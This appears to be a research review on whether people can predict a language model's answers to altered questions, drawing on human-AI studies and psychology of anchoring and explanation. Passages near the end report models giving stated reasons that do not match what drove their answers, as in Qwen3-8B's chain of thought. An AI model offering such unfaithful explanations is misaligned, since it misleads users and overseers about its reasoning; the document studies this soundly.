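People predicted answers much more accurately in an earlier experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, partly because they didn't have to predict every answer. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers what a model's explanation implied about its answers to related questions. The workers could use common sense to fill gaps, but had to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant. If the explanation didn't imply an answer, they marked the question as impossible to infer.

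On yes/no questions, the workers' inferences matched the model's real answers about 80% of the time. However, they could infer an answer to only 53% to 59% of the follow-up questions the GPT models wrote. If they had guessed at random on the rest, their overall accuracy would have been about 67%, not far above the 63% of Hong and Roth's volunteers.

One example shows how an explanation can itself lead people to expect the same answer. Asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 said "yes", because a BLT contains bacon and people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. Anyone who believes this explanation should expect another "yes" to the question of whether it is hard to find pork belly there. GPT-4 answered "no", so that prediction would have been wrong.

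Chen and colleagues also checked whether their test could detect a bad explanation. They took questions the model had answered correctly and made it justify the opposite answer. The match between the workers' inferences and the model's real answers fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. This shows that the workers used what they were given, which was both an answer and an explanation. If they had simply carried the stated answer over to the follow-up question, replacing it with the wrong one would also have reduced the match. The experiment had no condition without explanations, which would have helped to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the answer.

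Even with detailed instructions, workers disagreed about what an explanation implies. In one example, the model's explanation was that a monkey wouldn't outlive a human because monkeys live about 20 years and humans about 80. Some workers thought this was enough to predict the model's answer to whether turtles can outlive sharks, since it shows that the model compares lifespans. Others thought it wasn't, because the explanation doesn't mention turtles or sharks. Agreement between workers on the yes/no questions was 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some errors in experiments like these may therefore come from ambiguity about what the explanation covers. Forcing people to predict yes or no would hide that ambiguity.

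### Predicting the right answer instead of the model's answer

Celar and Byrne (2023) found strong signs that people asked to predict a model's answer often give their own answer instead. Their experiments used two fictional apps. One judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on facts such as their weight and how much they had drunk. The other judged whether a chemical was safe to handle, based on technical measurements. The second app used the same logic and values as the first, but with unfamiliar names.

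Participants saw 16 cases with the app's decisions and explanations, then predicted its decisions in 16 new cases. In the first experiment, 177 people were right 66% of the time about alcohol and 56% of the time about chemicals, where guessing would score 50%. About half had read causal explanations, for example that a man was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach. The others had read counterfactual ones, for example that an empty stomach would have put him over the limit. People rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful but predicted the app's decisions equally well with either kind.

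In a second experiment, 173 other people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. This time, those who had read counterfactual explanations matched the app's decisions more often. An explanation can therefore bring people's own judgement closer to a model's without making them better at predicting the model.

Celar and Byrne then reversed every decision and explanation, so that the alcohol app was always wrong. Another 184 people predicted the decisions correctly only 42% of the time for alcohol, compared with 52% for chemicals. Although they had just seen the app make 16 wrong decisions about drinking and driving, many still expected it to decide the next cases correctly. They were also more confident about alcohol than about chemicals, even though they did worse.

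No real app would be wrong every time, and all the cases were close to the legal limit, where mistakes are harder to spot. The participants also had no original answer to the same case to repeat, even though the explanations were called "counterfactual". But the result suggests another possible reason for the low score on presupposition flips. Hong and Roth's volunteers may have predicted what they thought was true, despite the instructions, and so done badly wherever GPT-4 disagreed with them. If an edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, someone who relies on their own knowledge may also predict the same answer twice, which would look the same as answer-consistency bias.

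### Experiments that leave no room for repetition

Most other human studies of altered inputs can't reveal the bias because of how they define the task. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people work with a model that classified wines or mushrooms. In the counterfactual task, which is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version, participants had to change one attribute so that the model's output would change. They did worse at this than at predicting the output for a given wine or mushroom.

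Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute the difference to having to reason backwards from the output. People who struggle to find an edit that would change a model's output may also fail to recognise one that somebody else has made, and so miss that the output will change. The two scores aren't directly comparable, though, because a random guess between two possible outputs is right half the time, while a random edit may be much less likely to change the output.

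The participants in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) also made the edits themselves. They tried to lower a text classifier's confidence in its label and could watch its predictions change in real time. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), people predict the effect of a given edit, but they have only two options, one for a decrease in the model's prediction and one for an increase or no change. Someone who picks the second option may expect either outcome, so the responses can't show how often people expected the model to repeat its prediction.

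*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) comes closer. Participants saw a recommendation of food or medicine for an alien, along with the rules behind it, and had to say whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether the recommendation suited it. The researchers balanced the questions so that "yes" and "no" were right equally often. But participants had the complete rules, so they could work out every answer. The experiment therefore tests how well people follow rules, and provides little evidence about what they expect from a model whose rules they can't see. Even following the rules was hard. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed only 367, mainly because the rest failed the practice questions, although many of those who failed seem to have been rushing to get paid.

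Two larger studies examine what people expect from language models without asking them to predict a particular answer. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) examines how seeing one answer changes people's beliefs about whether the model will get another question right. The researchers trained a model to predict these changes. It predicts that a wrong answer about chemistry will probably change what people expect on a question about metabolism, while a right answer about a sitcom won't change what they expect in arithmetic. People seem to generalise mainly between questions that look related, as an original question and its follow-up nearly always do. But expecting a model to be right again is different from expecting it to repeat its answer, because if an edit to the question changes the correct answer, a model that repeats itself can't be right both times.

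In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, a study with 2,976 participants, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined how consistent a model's responses seem to people, meaning how likely the model seems to give a similar response if someone runs the same prompt again. The usual automatic measures didn't match people's ratings very well, so people's impression of a model's consistency can differ from its measured consistency even when the prompt stays the same.

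## Why people might expect the same answer again

If people do overestimate how often a model will repeat its answer, psychology offers several possible reasons. Nearly all of them come from research on other judgements, such as guesses about quantities or about how a person will behave, and none of the experiments on predicting a model's next answer was designed to test them. The remedy depends on which reason is right. Someone who stops thinking too early may only need more time, while someone who believes that machines treat every case alike would need to learn more about machines.

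### Stopping too close to the first answer

The oldest explanation is that people start from a value they already have and adjust it too little. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) proposed it in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, where they reported an experiment that used a wheel of fortune. The median estimate of Africa's share of UN members was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

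In another experiment, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and then raised the result, but not nearly enough. A model's original answer is more like these partial products than like the number from the wheel, because it contains information about the answer people are trying to predict.

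Epley and Gilovich (2006) concluded in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* that people adjust too little from a starting value because they usually stop at the first value that seems plausible. For example, an American who doesn't know when George Washington became president may start from 1776, realise that this is too early, and move forward until the year no longer looks wrong. They will probably stop before 1789, the correct year.

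This explanation may not apply to predicting a model. *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (Epley and Gilovich, 2001) found signs of adjustment when people thought of the starting number themselves and knew it was wrong, but not when the experimenter supplied it. In counterfactual simulation, the researchers supply the original answer, and it may well be the right prediction for the follow-up question too, so people might have no reason to start adjusting. However, the later experiments by Lieder and colleagues found the same effects of time and accuracy costs with both kinds of starting number, which suggests that the difference is less sharp.

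On a yes/no question, where people can adjust only their confidence, the effect should depend on how strong the edit is. Suppose someone starts out 95% confident that the model will repeat its answer, and the edit to the question should lower their confidence to 40%. If they make only four-fifths of that adjustment, they stop at 51% and predict a repeat. If the edit should lower their confidence to 5%, making four-fifths of the adjustment takes them to 23%, and they correctly predict a change. Insufficient adjustment should therefore cause people to miss changes mostly when edits are moderately strong, and rarely when edits clearly call for a different answer.

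People who wrongly predict a repeated answer should also be less confident in that prediction than people who rightly predict one. Hong and Roth's confidence ratings don't quite measure this, because the volunteers rated how confident they were that they could reason about the robot's answer, and they did so before choosing yes or no.

Numerical anchors may also affect language models, which matters when they are used to predict another model's answers. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases, including anchoring, and found each bias in at least some of the models. But the tests covered the models' own decisions, such as how much of a budget to spend, not their predictions about another model.

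### Reasons that the first answer brings to mind

Strack and Mussweiler (1997) proposed a different mechanism in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*. When people consider whether a value could be right, they look for facts that would fit it. Those facts are then easier to recall and influence the next judgement, even if the person has rejected the value.

In one experiment by Strack and Mussweiler, people first said whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than a certain height. That number then affected their estimates of the gate's height more than their estimates of its width. This makes sense if people had been thinking of facts about tall or short buildings. It is hard to explain if they had only kept the number in mind, since a number can serve as a starting point for either estimate. In a later experiment, Mussweiler and Strack (2000) asked Germans whether the average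 new car cost more or less than a certain price. People given a high price were quicker to recognise words associated with expensive cars, and those given a low price were quicker to recognise words associated with cheap cars.

This explanation carries over to yes/no answers more easily, because it doesn't need a scale. Someone who reads that the robot said Oscars can't replace bowling pins may think of several reasons: the statuettes are the wrong shape, they're valuable, and the ball would damage them. The follow-up question changes the statuettes' shape, size and weight, but the person still has the other two reasons in mind, and both support another "no". If the robot had said "yes", the same person might have thought about how an Oscar is nearly as tall as a bowling pin and would fall over when hit.

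In one of the sample reasons in Hong and Roth's guidelines, a participant similarly takes the robot's "no" to mean that it thinks something is unlikely, and so expects another "no". As with the guidelines' "typical patterns", volunteers who gave such reasons may only have been following the advice.

If selective recall is the cause, thinking of reasons for the opposite answer should reduce the bias. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) tested this in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*. A researcher asked German car mechanics and dealers to value a used car, telling some that a friend thought it was worth 2,800 marks and others that the friend thought it was worth 5,000. The experts who heard the higher figure valued the car about 1,000 marks higher than those who heard the lower one. When the researcher also asked why the friend's figure might be wrong, the gap shrank to about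 350 marks. The prediction experiments didn't include the equivalent question, which would be to ask people why the AI model might have given the other answer.

### Treating an answer as a sign of character

People also expect someone to repeat an answer when they take it as a sign of what that person is like. In *The Psychometrics of Everyday Life*, Kunda and Nisbett (1986) asked people, in effect, how likely it is that someone who is more honest than another person on one occasion will also be more honest on the next. The answer would be 50% if behaviour on one occasion didn't help predict behaviour on the next. People's estimates for this kind of social behaviour were close to 80%, but the available records of real behaviour implied a figure only slightly above 50%.

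They were much more accurate about abilities such as spelling or scoring in basketball. Kunda and Nisbett concluded that people judge consistency well only when they have long experience of the behaviour and can easily score it. A model's yes/no answers are as easy to score as a spelling test. But few people have watched a model answer hundreds of questions and then answer altered versions of them, so on this theory their estimates could be badly wrong.

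People might also expect repetition because they tend to see behaviour as evidence of character even when circumstances explain it. In *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967), Jones and Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimate the writer's real opinion on a scale from 10 to 70, where higher meant more favourable. When the writers had chosen their side, the average estimates were about 60 for the favourable essay and 17 for the critical one. When the students knew that someone else had assigned the side, the estimates were 44 and 23, so they only partly allowed for the assignment.

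If this happened with GPT-4, someone would see the "no" about the Oscars, decide that the robot is literal-minded or protective of valuable things, and expect the same attitude to determine the next answer. They would give too little weight to the changed circumstances in the follow-up question. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether people predict a model's answers this way, but *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people think of an AI's competence as a general trait. They expected an AI agent's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

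In *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), 911 people predicted whether ChatGPT would solve school maths problems. They lowered their expectations more after it failed a problem that humans find easy than after it failed one that humans find hard. This would be a sensible way to judge a pupil, but the version of ChatGPT in the experiment did no better on the easy problems than on the hard ones.

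In a further experiment, 117 people made 60 choices about whether to give a task to a human or an AI, and saw the result each time. The AI was better at one type of task and worse at the other, so it was best to use it for only one. At the end, 34% chose the AI for both types if it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% if the researchers had presented it as a "black box". Seeing an AI as human-like seems to make people more willing to infer its general ability from its success at one type of task.

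General ability is different from a tendency to repeat answers, and a person who thinks GPT-4 is very capable should expect it to change its answer when the facts change. In the *Artificial Societies Benchmark* comparison, most models gave the same answers to reworded questions about values more often than people did, so the belief that character is stable may be less mistaken about models than about people.

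### Expecting machines to be uniform

People may expect an AI model to repeat its first answer because they think machines are all alike. The main evidence is *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023), which reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants in total. In one study, 205 people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly care had been cut from 56 hours to 32 by mistake. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely another algorithm was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky, and the second group rated how likely another person was to do so. On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

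The researchers attribute the difference to a belief that algorithms are more alike than people are. In a second study, 502 participants rated how similar algorithms are to one another at 5.60 out of 7, and how similar people are at 4.46. This gap in ratings statistically accounted for most of the extra generalisation. Participants who knew more about algorithms generalised just as widely as those who knew less.

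A third study tested the explanation more directly by telling some participants that the states' algorithms came from different contractors and had little in common. Their rating for the second algorithm was 4.64, compared with 5.28 for participants who weren't told this. Ratings for humans were about 4.4 in both cases. That single sentence removed most of the effect, so a general dislike of algorithms probably can't explain it.

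Longoni and colleagues studied whether an error by one algorithm makes people expect errors from a different algorithm. To apply this to answer-consistency bias, we have to assume someone who thinks all algorithms are alike also thinks each algorithm treats all questions alike. That is plausible, but someone could also believe all chatbots are equally erratic.

English, Denison and Friedman (2022), in *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates*, cite earlier findings that people expect machines to overlook what is distinctive about a case. For example, patients think a computer is less able than a human doctor to recognise that their condition is unusual. Someone who believes this might notice a new fact in a follow-up question and still expect the model to miss it.

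In one of their own experiments, 707 people read about a taxi that had either injured a woman or rushed her to hospital. The evidence that it belonged to the Blue Taxi Company was either a witness's testimony or the company's share of the taxis in the area. Participants predicted whether a human judge and a computer judge would punish or reward the company. They expected the human judge to give more weight to the witness, but the computer to treat both kinds of evidence alike.

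This is the best available evidence that people expect machines in particular to repeat themselves, but it is fragile. Four earlier experiments with similar stories found no such difference between the judges. A sixth experiment found the difference again, but only when the story came without the cartoon pictures used in the first four. The participants also never saw a previous verdict that the judge could repeat.

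### Generalising between questions that look alike

People may sometimes expect a repeated answer without having any theory of people or machines. In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (1987), Shepard argued that humans and animals expect similar things to have similar consequences, and that this expectation falls off exponentially with the psychological distance between the things. If two questions seem similar, people will expect the same response to both. But questions with similar wording can depend on different facts, as in the questions about whether all birds or some birds fly.

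*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, is the largest study of how people generalise from one answer of a language model to another. Participants on the survey platform Prolific estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw the model's response to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tests, on subjects ranging from law to logic puzzles.

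Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's estimates, so Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would. They used it to choose most of the later pairs and collected 18,972 responses in total.

The researchers then tested how well computer models could predict whether people would change their estimates after seeing the first answer, using 492 new pairs of questions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, BERT scored 0.81 using the text of the questions and whether the first answer was right. A simpler method that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same test raised this to 0.69. So people's generalisations depend on what the two questions are about, in ways regular enough for a computer to learn. People also seem to learn more from wrong answers than from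 right ones. For random pairs, BERT's predicted chance of a changed estimate averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

Similarity between questions can mislead people. In two nearly identical puzzles, Alice, Bob and Claire swap positions during a football match. One puzzle asks where Claire ends up, and the other asks about Alice. People who saw a correct answer to one became more confident that the model would solve the other, but Llama-2, an older model from Meta, solved only the one about Claire.

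A smaller experiment within the study suggests why this happens. Participants saw answers from people and language models without knowing which were which, and their revised estimates matched the people's later performance better than the models'. Perhaps people tend to use the same knowledge to answer questions that look alike to us, but models don't always. Participants' comments show that they also considered more than similarity. One wrote that "The LLM had a problem with an easy question", and another that a question was "just math", so the model should know the answer.

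All these estimates are about whether the model will be right, not which answer it will give. Someone who sees a model correctly answer "yes" to the question about Mount Fuji might expect it to be right again, and so to answer "no" to the version with the higher sea level. Or they might expect it to repeat its first answer and say "yes". Only the second kind of generalisation produces answer-consistency bias, and Vafa and colleagues didn't measure it.

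Hong and Roth's data could show whether surface similarity affects people's expectations. If people judge by wording, they should expect more repetition when an edit swaps a single word than when it adds background facts. A predictor who understood the target models would expect less repetition after the single-word swaps, since those flipped slightly more answers.

### Reasons to expect a change

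Some habits of thought, including one from ordinary conversation, should make people expect too many changes. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that listeners assume a speaker will be relevant and won't give more information than necessary. Hong and Roth used his principles to design their edits, but the principles could also affect how people read those edits. If someone repeats the question about the Oscars with a new condition, it's natural to assume the condition matters.

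Some evidence suggests that when people answer a repeated question themselves, they assume it asks for something new. Strack, Schwarz and Wänke (1991) asked people how happy they were and how satisfied they were with their lives. When the two questions seemed to come from separate surveys, the answers were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.96. When they appeared together in one survey, the correlation fell to 0.75, apparently because people made this assumption about the second question. It is unknown whether people also expect an AI model to treat the second question as new.

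People's other habit is to answer the question themselves and assume that the model will agree. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) argues that people understand AI systems the way they understand other people, by projecting their own beliefs onto them. Its participants expected the AI to be right most of the time. Similarly, in Celar and Byrne's experiment, many people still expected an app to judge drink-driving cases correctly after watching it get 16 in a row wrong. The shortcut is tempting enough that *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns its language-model predictors that assuming a correct answer "will NOT work".

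People don't always project their own opinion onto a machine. In another experiment by English and colleagues, one group rated how likely they would be to convict a bus company whose bus might have killed a dog, while other groups rated how likely a human judge or a computer judge would be to do so. On a seven-point scale, the ratings averaged 4.36 for the participants, 4.61 for the human judge and 5.30 for the computer. People expected another person to decide roughly as they would, and the computer to be harsher. They may rely on their own view mainly when a question has a correct answer that they think any competent machine would know.

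This habit can look like answer-consistency bias when an edit doesn't change the correct answer. But if most edits reverse the correct answer and the model was usually right the first time, the habit could hide a real tendency to expect the same answer again.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these causes could operate at once, and most of them would be consistent with a high repetition rate. But changing the task should affect them differently.

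The most informative change would be to make the original answer worthless as evidence. Researchers could toss a coin, order the target model to answer "yes" or "no" accordingly, and tell the predictor they had done so. They would then ask the model the follow-up question without dictating its answer. Someone who had repeated original answers only because those answers were the best available guide would have no reason to repeat this one. If people who saw "yes" still predicted "yes" more often than people who saw "no", the answer would be influencing them in some other way, as the number on the wheel did.

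Describing the answerer as a person should strengthen the belief in stable character and weaken the belief that machines behave uniformly, which would separate the two. A milder change in description might not be enough. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), messages that presented language models as companions seemed to increase the mental capacities people attributed to them. The effects on how much people relied on the models' answers were less clear, although presenting the models as machines may have made people rely less on inconsistent answers.

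A time limit is less useful, because several explanations imply more repetition when people are in a hurry. The table shows what would happen in each case if only one explanation were true. These predictions are inferences from the theories, since nobody appears to have run the comparisons with an AI model as the target.

| Explanation | A coin decides the original answer | Time is short | The target is described as a person | The questions look alike but differ in a decisive fact |
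|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little adjustment | People still lean towards it | More repeats | No difference | Few repeats, if people notice the fact |
| Supporting facts come to mind | People still lean towards it | Slightly more repeats, with less time to think of opposing facts | No difference | Repeats, unless the fact removes the reasons they thought of |
| Stable character | A weaker lean, as with the assigned essays | More repeats, if people consider circumstances last | More repeats | Many repeats, because circumstances count for too little |
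| Uniform machines | No lean | No difference | Fewer repeats | Many repeats, because people expect the machine to miss the fact |
| Similar questions get the same answer | Little or no lean | More repeats, because wording is quicker to compare than meaning | Little difference | Many repeats |
| Every edit matters | No lean | More predicted changes | Little difference | Predicted changes |
| People's own view of the truth | No lean | Little difference, if they know the answer at once | More reliance on their own view | Predicted changes, if the correct answer changes and the model was right before |

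## How an explanation changes a prediction

If people predict a repeated answer because they don't know what the first one depended on, an explanation should help by giving them that information. But it could also make the first answer seem so reasonable that they expect it again. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger when people predict an AI model's answers, although there is some evidence about each.

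### Checking the follow-up question against a reason

Hong and Roth asked volunteers to write a few sentences after each guess about how they had made it. When the robot gave no explanation, people often guessed that it would repeat its first answer. When it gave one, they often switched to what Hong and Roth call criterion matching, at least if the follow-up question referred to something in the explanation. They found a reason in the explanation, checked whether it still applied, and kept or changed the answer accordingly.

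In the guidelines' example about languages in Brazil, the robot answers "no" to the question about Chinese and explains that people there don't commonly speak it. The follow-up question is about Portuguese. Portuguese is commonly spoken in Brazil, so it meets the criterion in the explanation, and the prediction changes to "yes".

In an example of less tidy reasoning, a volunteer read an explanation that the National School Lunch Program provides free or reduced-price lunches to eligible students, and concluded, "So few students are guaranteed lunch at school in the US." Hong and Roth don't print the question, but it was probably a scalar adjustment that replaced a word like "all" with "few". If so, the explanation shows why the original answer was "no", since a program for eligible students leaves some students out. But it doesn't show how many, and the new question depends on that. The volunteer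 had to guess how many and assume that GPT-4 would make the same guess.

Criterion matching works only if the edit is relevant to the model's stated reason, the predictor judges the edit's effect as the model would, and the model applies the same reason when it answers again.

We also can't be sure that volunteers who wrote about a criterion had used one. They wrote their justifications after guessing, so these too are post-hoc explanations that may not describe what really happened. The guidelines also encouraged volunteers to quote the explanation and gave the Brazil example as a model of good writing.

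### Explanations that don't settle the answer

Hong and Roth quote four of the justifications, and only the one about school lunches illustrates an explanation that helped. They don't report how common each kind was.

In one case, the volunteer didn't need an explanation, because the follow-up question was close to a paraphrase of the original and repeating the answer was already the right prediction. The explanation added that the National Zoo in Washington "does not currently house harbor seals", and the volunteer took this as further support. Hong and Roth call this a ceiling effect, meaning that accuracy was already too high to rise much. Accuracy can't rise on a single item that someone has already got right, but the volunteers still got between 18% and 24% of the easier kinds of question wrong, so there were still errors for explanations to correct.

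An explanation can also leave out the condition that the follow-up question changes. One volunteer had to predict whether the robot would still think a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800. The explanation described this as possible "if all conditions align" but didn't name the condition that the follow-up changed, and the volunteer was "not sure" what the robot would now think.

Karvonen and colleagues found a similar gap in the chain-of-thought explanations of Qwen3-8B, a small language model. A user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, but the model wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. When the researchers replaced Wilson's name with a fictional one, the character was peace-seeking in only 3 of 30. The model's knowledge of the real Wilson apparently overrode the request. Yet 27 of the 30 chains of thought didn't mention how to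 portray him, so reading those 27 would have given no reason to expect the name to matter.

Hase and Bansal's "bittersweet" review shows how a reason can look like a usable criterion and still not apply. Under Anchor's rule, the word "bittersweet" was sufficient for a positive label. The rule didn't establish that the word was also necessary, so it didn't imply that the label would turn negative without it. The label did turn negative after the edit removed the word, but anyone who had inferred this from the rule would have been right by luck.

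For the same review, LIME, which gives each word a weight, was misleading rather than just uninformative. It picked out five words, including the three that the edit changed, but gave each of them a weight below 0.04, compared with a baseline of 0.91. A participant who added these up would have confidently predicted no change.

Explanations in ordinary language have the same problem when they list several reasons, as GPT-4's account of the Oscars does. If any one of those reasons was enough for a "no", reshaping the statuettes would leave the answer unchanged, but if the "no" depended on all of them, the answer would change. A longer list makes the original answer look more convincing, but it also makes it harder for a reader to tell what happens when one reason no longer applies.

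In Hong and Roth's last example, a detail in the explanation seems to have misled a volunteer, who noticed that it contrasted mail carriers with people in riskier jobs and concluded that "police officers will be judged dangerous". The comparison doesn't show which jobs GPT-4 would judge dangerous, though the volunteer's inference was sensible. Hong and Roth use the example to illustrate people who were right when they followed a simple rule, then switched to a wrong answer after reading the explanation. If that rule was to predict that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer, the explanation reduced both predictions of repetition and accuracy.

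A criterion can also be clear, relevant and false. When Karvonen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it picked *Phineas and Ferb* all 30 times. The reason in its chain of thought was that the show "was a big hit". The show was also first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it only 4 times out of 30. Moving a show down a list doesn't make it less famous, so a reader who applied the stated criterion perfectly would have predicted the same choice and missed the change because of the explanation.

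### More confidence than accuracy

When Hong and Roth's volunteers were given explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose by only two percentage points. Part of this rise in confidence may come from practice, or from guidelines that asked how well people could "reason about" the answer, since an explanation gives them more to reason about. But larger experiments that controlled the order of the materials found similar results.

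Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional language model called Theta. Adding an explanation to Theta's answer raised the share of people who agreed with it from 67% to 78% when the answer was right, and from 78% to 83% when it was wrong. People agreed more with the wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Confidence rose by more than half a point on a seven-point scale in both cases.

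The explanations also made people less curious. Among people who saw a correct answer, 71% of those given no explanation said they would probably ask Theta a follow-up question, compared with 28% of those given one. The drop was nearly as large for wrong answers. This could matter for answer-consistency bias, because follow-up questions are the main way an ordinary user could discover when a model changes its answer.

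Even the length of an explanation can raise confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people how likely it was that a model's answer was correct. In one experiment with 179 participants, answers came with a long explanation, a short one, or only a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were most confident after the long explanations and least confident after the bare phrases. But the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, the chance that a participant was more confident in the right one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation. Guessing would give 50%.

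Both of these experiments measured whether people believed the first answer, and neither asked them to predict a second one. Hase and Bansal's test did involve prediction, and there too the explanations people rated more highly didn't clearly help them predict better.

### An explained answer seems more likely

Older psychology experiments give reason to worry that explanations could strengthen people's expectation that a model will repeat its first answer. In these experiments, people who explained why something might be true became more confident that it was, and they kept some of that confidence after the evidence was withdrawn.

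In the classic demonstration, *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave 60 students descriptions of one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. Half read that the successful firefighter preferred risky choices and the unsuccessful one was cautious, and the other half read the reverse. Some students then learned that the researchers had invented both cases. Finally, all the students estimated how often good and bad firefighters would choose the risky option in five new situations.

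Among students who never learned that the cases were fictitious, average estimates of the difference between good and bad firefighters were 81 percentage points apart, depending on which pair of firefighters they had read about. Among students who did learn this, the gap was 36 points. It should have been zero, since they no longer had any evidence. But among students who had written an explanation of the pattern before learning that the cases were fictitious, the gap was 68 points.

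Anderson and colleagues think this happens because people build an explanation to fit the outcome and can then rely on the explanation alone. A student who has pictured a brave firefighter running into a burning building no longer needs the invented case as evidence. Each group had only ten students, but the effect of explaining was statistically significant.

Predicting a model's answer is fairly similar. The follow-up question about the Oscars removes one of the reasons for the original answer, just as the researchers removed the evidence about firefighters. Someone who has accepted the idea that Oscars and bowling pins are "fundamentally different objects" may still expect a "no" for reasons that no longer apply to the question.

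The students wrote their own explanations, whereas Hong and Roth's volunteers read GPT-4's. Koehler's review of such experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), suggests that writing may not be essential. Koehler argues that people who explain a possibility temporarily assume it is true and then see how well it accounts for the evidence, and that any task requiring this assumption is enough to raise their confidence in it. A reader probably has to do much the same to follow a model's argument for "no". Tešić and Hahn also note that some features of an explanation, including its simplicity, make people more likely to believe it. Language models are good at producing simple, fluent explanations.

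On this account, the explanation should make people more confident in the original answer and more inclined to repeat it. The volunteers' confidence did rise, but it is unknown whether they repeated the answer more often.

### Reasons for the other answer

If reasons for an answer make people more likely to stick with it, reasons against it should make them more willing to change it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found this effect in car experts. When the researcher asked the experts why a friend's valuation might be wrong, its influence on their own valuation fell by about two-thirds. Psychologists call this strategy of thinking of reasons against an answer "considering the opposite".

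In a second study, Mussweiler and colleagues found that the effects of the anchor and of considering the opposite are additive. The two shift a judgement in different directions, and neither effect depends on the other. This suggests that considering the opposite offsets an anchor without removing it. If the same is true of predictions about AI models, asking everyone to think of reasons an answer might change would help people who expect too much repetition, but would lead people without this bias to predict too many changes.

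Anderson and colleagues proposed a similar remedy for their students, who would explain the opposite pattern after learning that the cases were fictitious. They also suggested having people list possible reasons for both patterns before seeing any evidence. Similarly, a volunteer in the bowling-pin study could think about why GPT-4 might have said "yes" to the Oscars, or list what might matter to GPT-4 before seeing its answer.

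Most explanations written by language models do the opposite, because they support the answer the model gave. Occasionally they contain the counterargument by accident. Theta, for example, wrongly answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation included population figures that put the share nearer to half. Kim and colleagues found that people agreed with 83% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, but with only 70% when it contradicted itself. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so the questions that produced them may have differed in other ways.

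A model can also express doubt about its answer. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were much less confident in an answer that began with "I am not sure". The model used such phrases whether or not it was unsure. When the researchers looked only at responses whose wording matched the probability the model had assigned to its answer, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An accurate expression of doubt might also help people predict the model's answers, by indicating that it was nearly undecided, but it wouldn't show which edits matter.

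### Explanations that include what would change the answer

The most useful explanation for this purpose would describe what would have changed the model's answer. For the Oscars, it might be "I would say yes if they had the size, shape and weight of bowling pins." It should also cover changes that wouldn't affect the answer. For example, "I would say no even then, because people don't throw balls at awards" gives people a good reason to expect the model to repeat its answer.

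The gain from such an explanation is easy to calculate for someone who relies on it completely, and predicts a change only when the edit meets the stated condition. With p, H and F as before (the flip rate, the share of real changes foreseen and the false-change rate):

gain in accuracy over always repeating = pH − (1 − p)F

The repetition rate falls by pH + (1 − p)F. Both terms are positive, so any explanation that makes people expect changes will lower this rate, even if it gives the wrong conditions for them. Accuracy improves only if the correctly predicted changes outnumber the false ones.

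Whether an explanation helps also depends on how well the person could predict without it. Suppose the model changes half its answers, and the explanation gives H = 0.6 and F = 0.3. Someone who follows the explanation will be right 65% of the time. This is an improvement for someone who would otherwise be right 55% of the time, but it would make someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time less accurate.

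At least two studies have tested explanations of this type, without clear success. Hase and Bansal's Decision Boundary method showed participants a series of edits that flipped the label. The gain in accuracy was small, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +14 percentage points. In Celar and Byrne's study, counterfactual explanations helped people predict an app's decisions no better than causal ones did.

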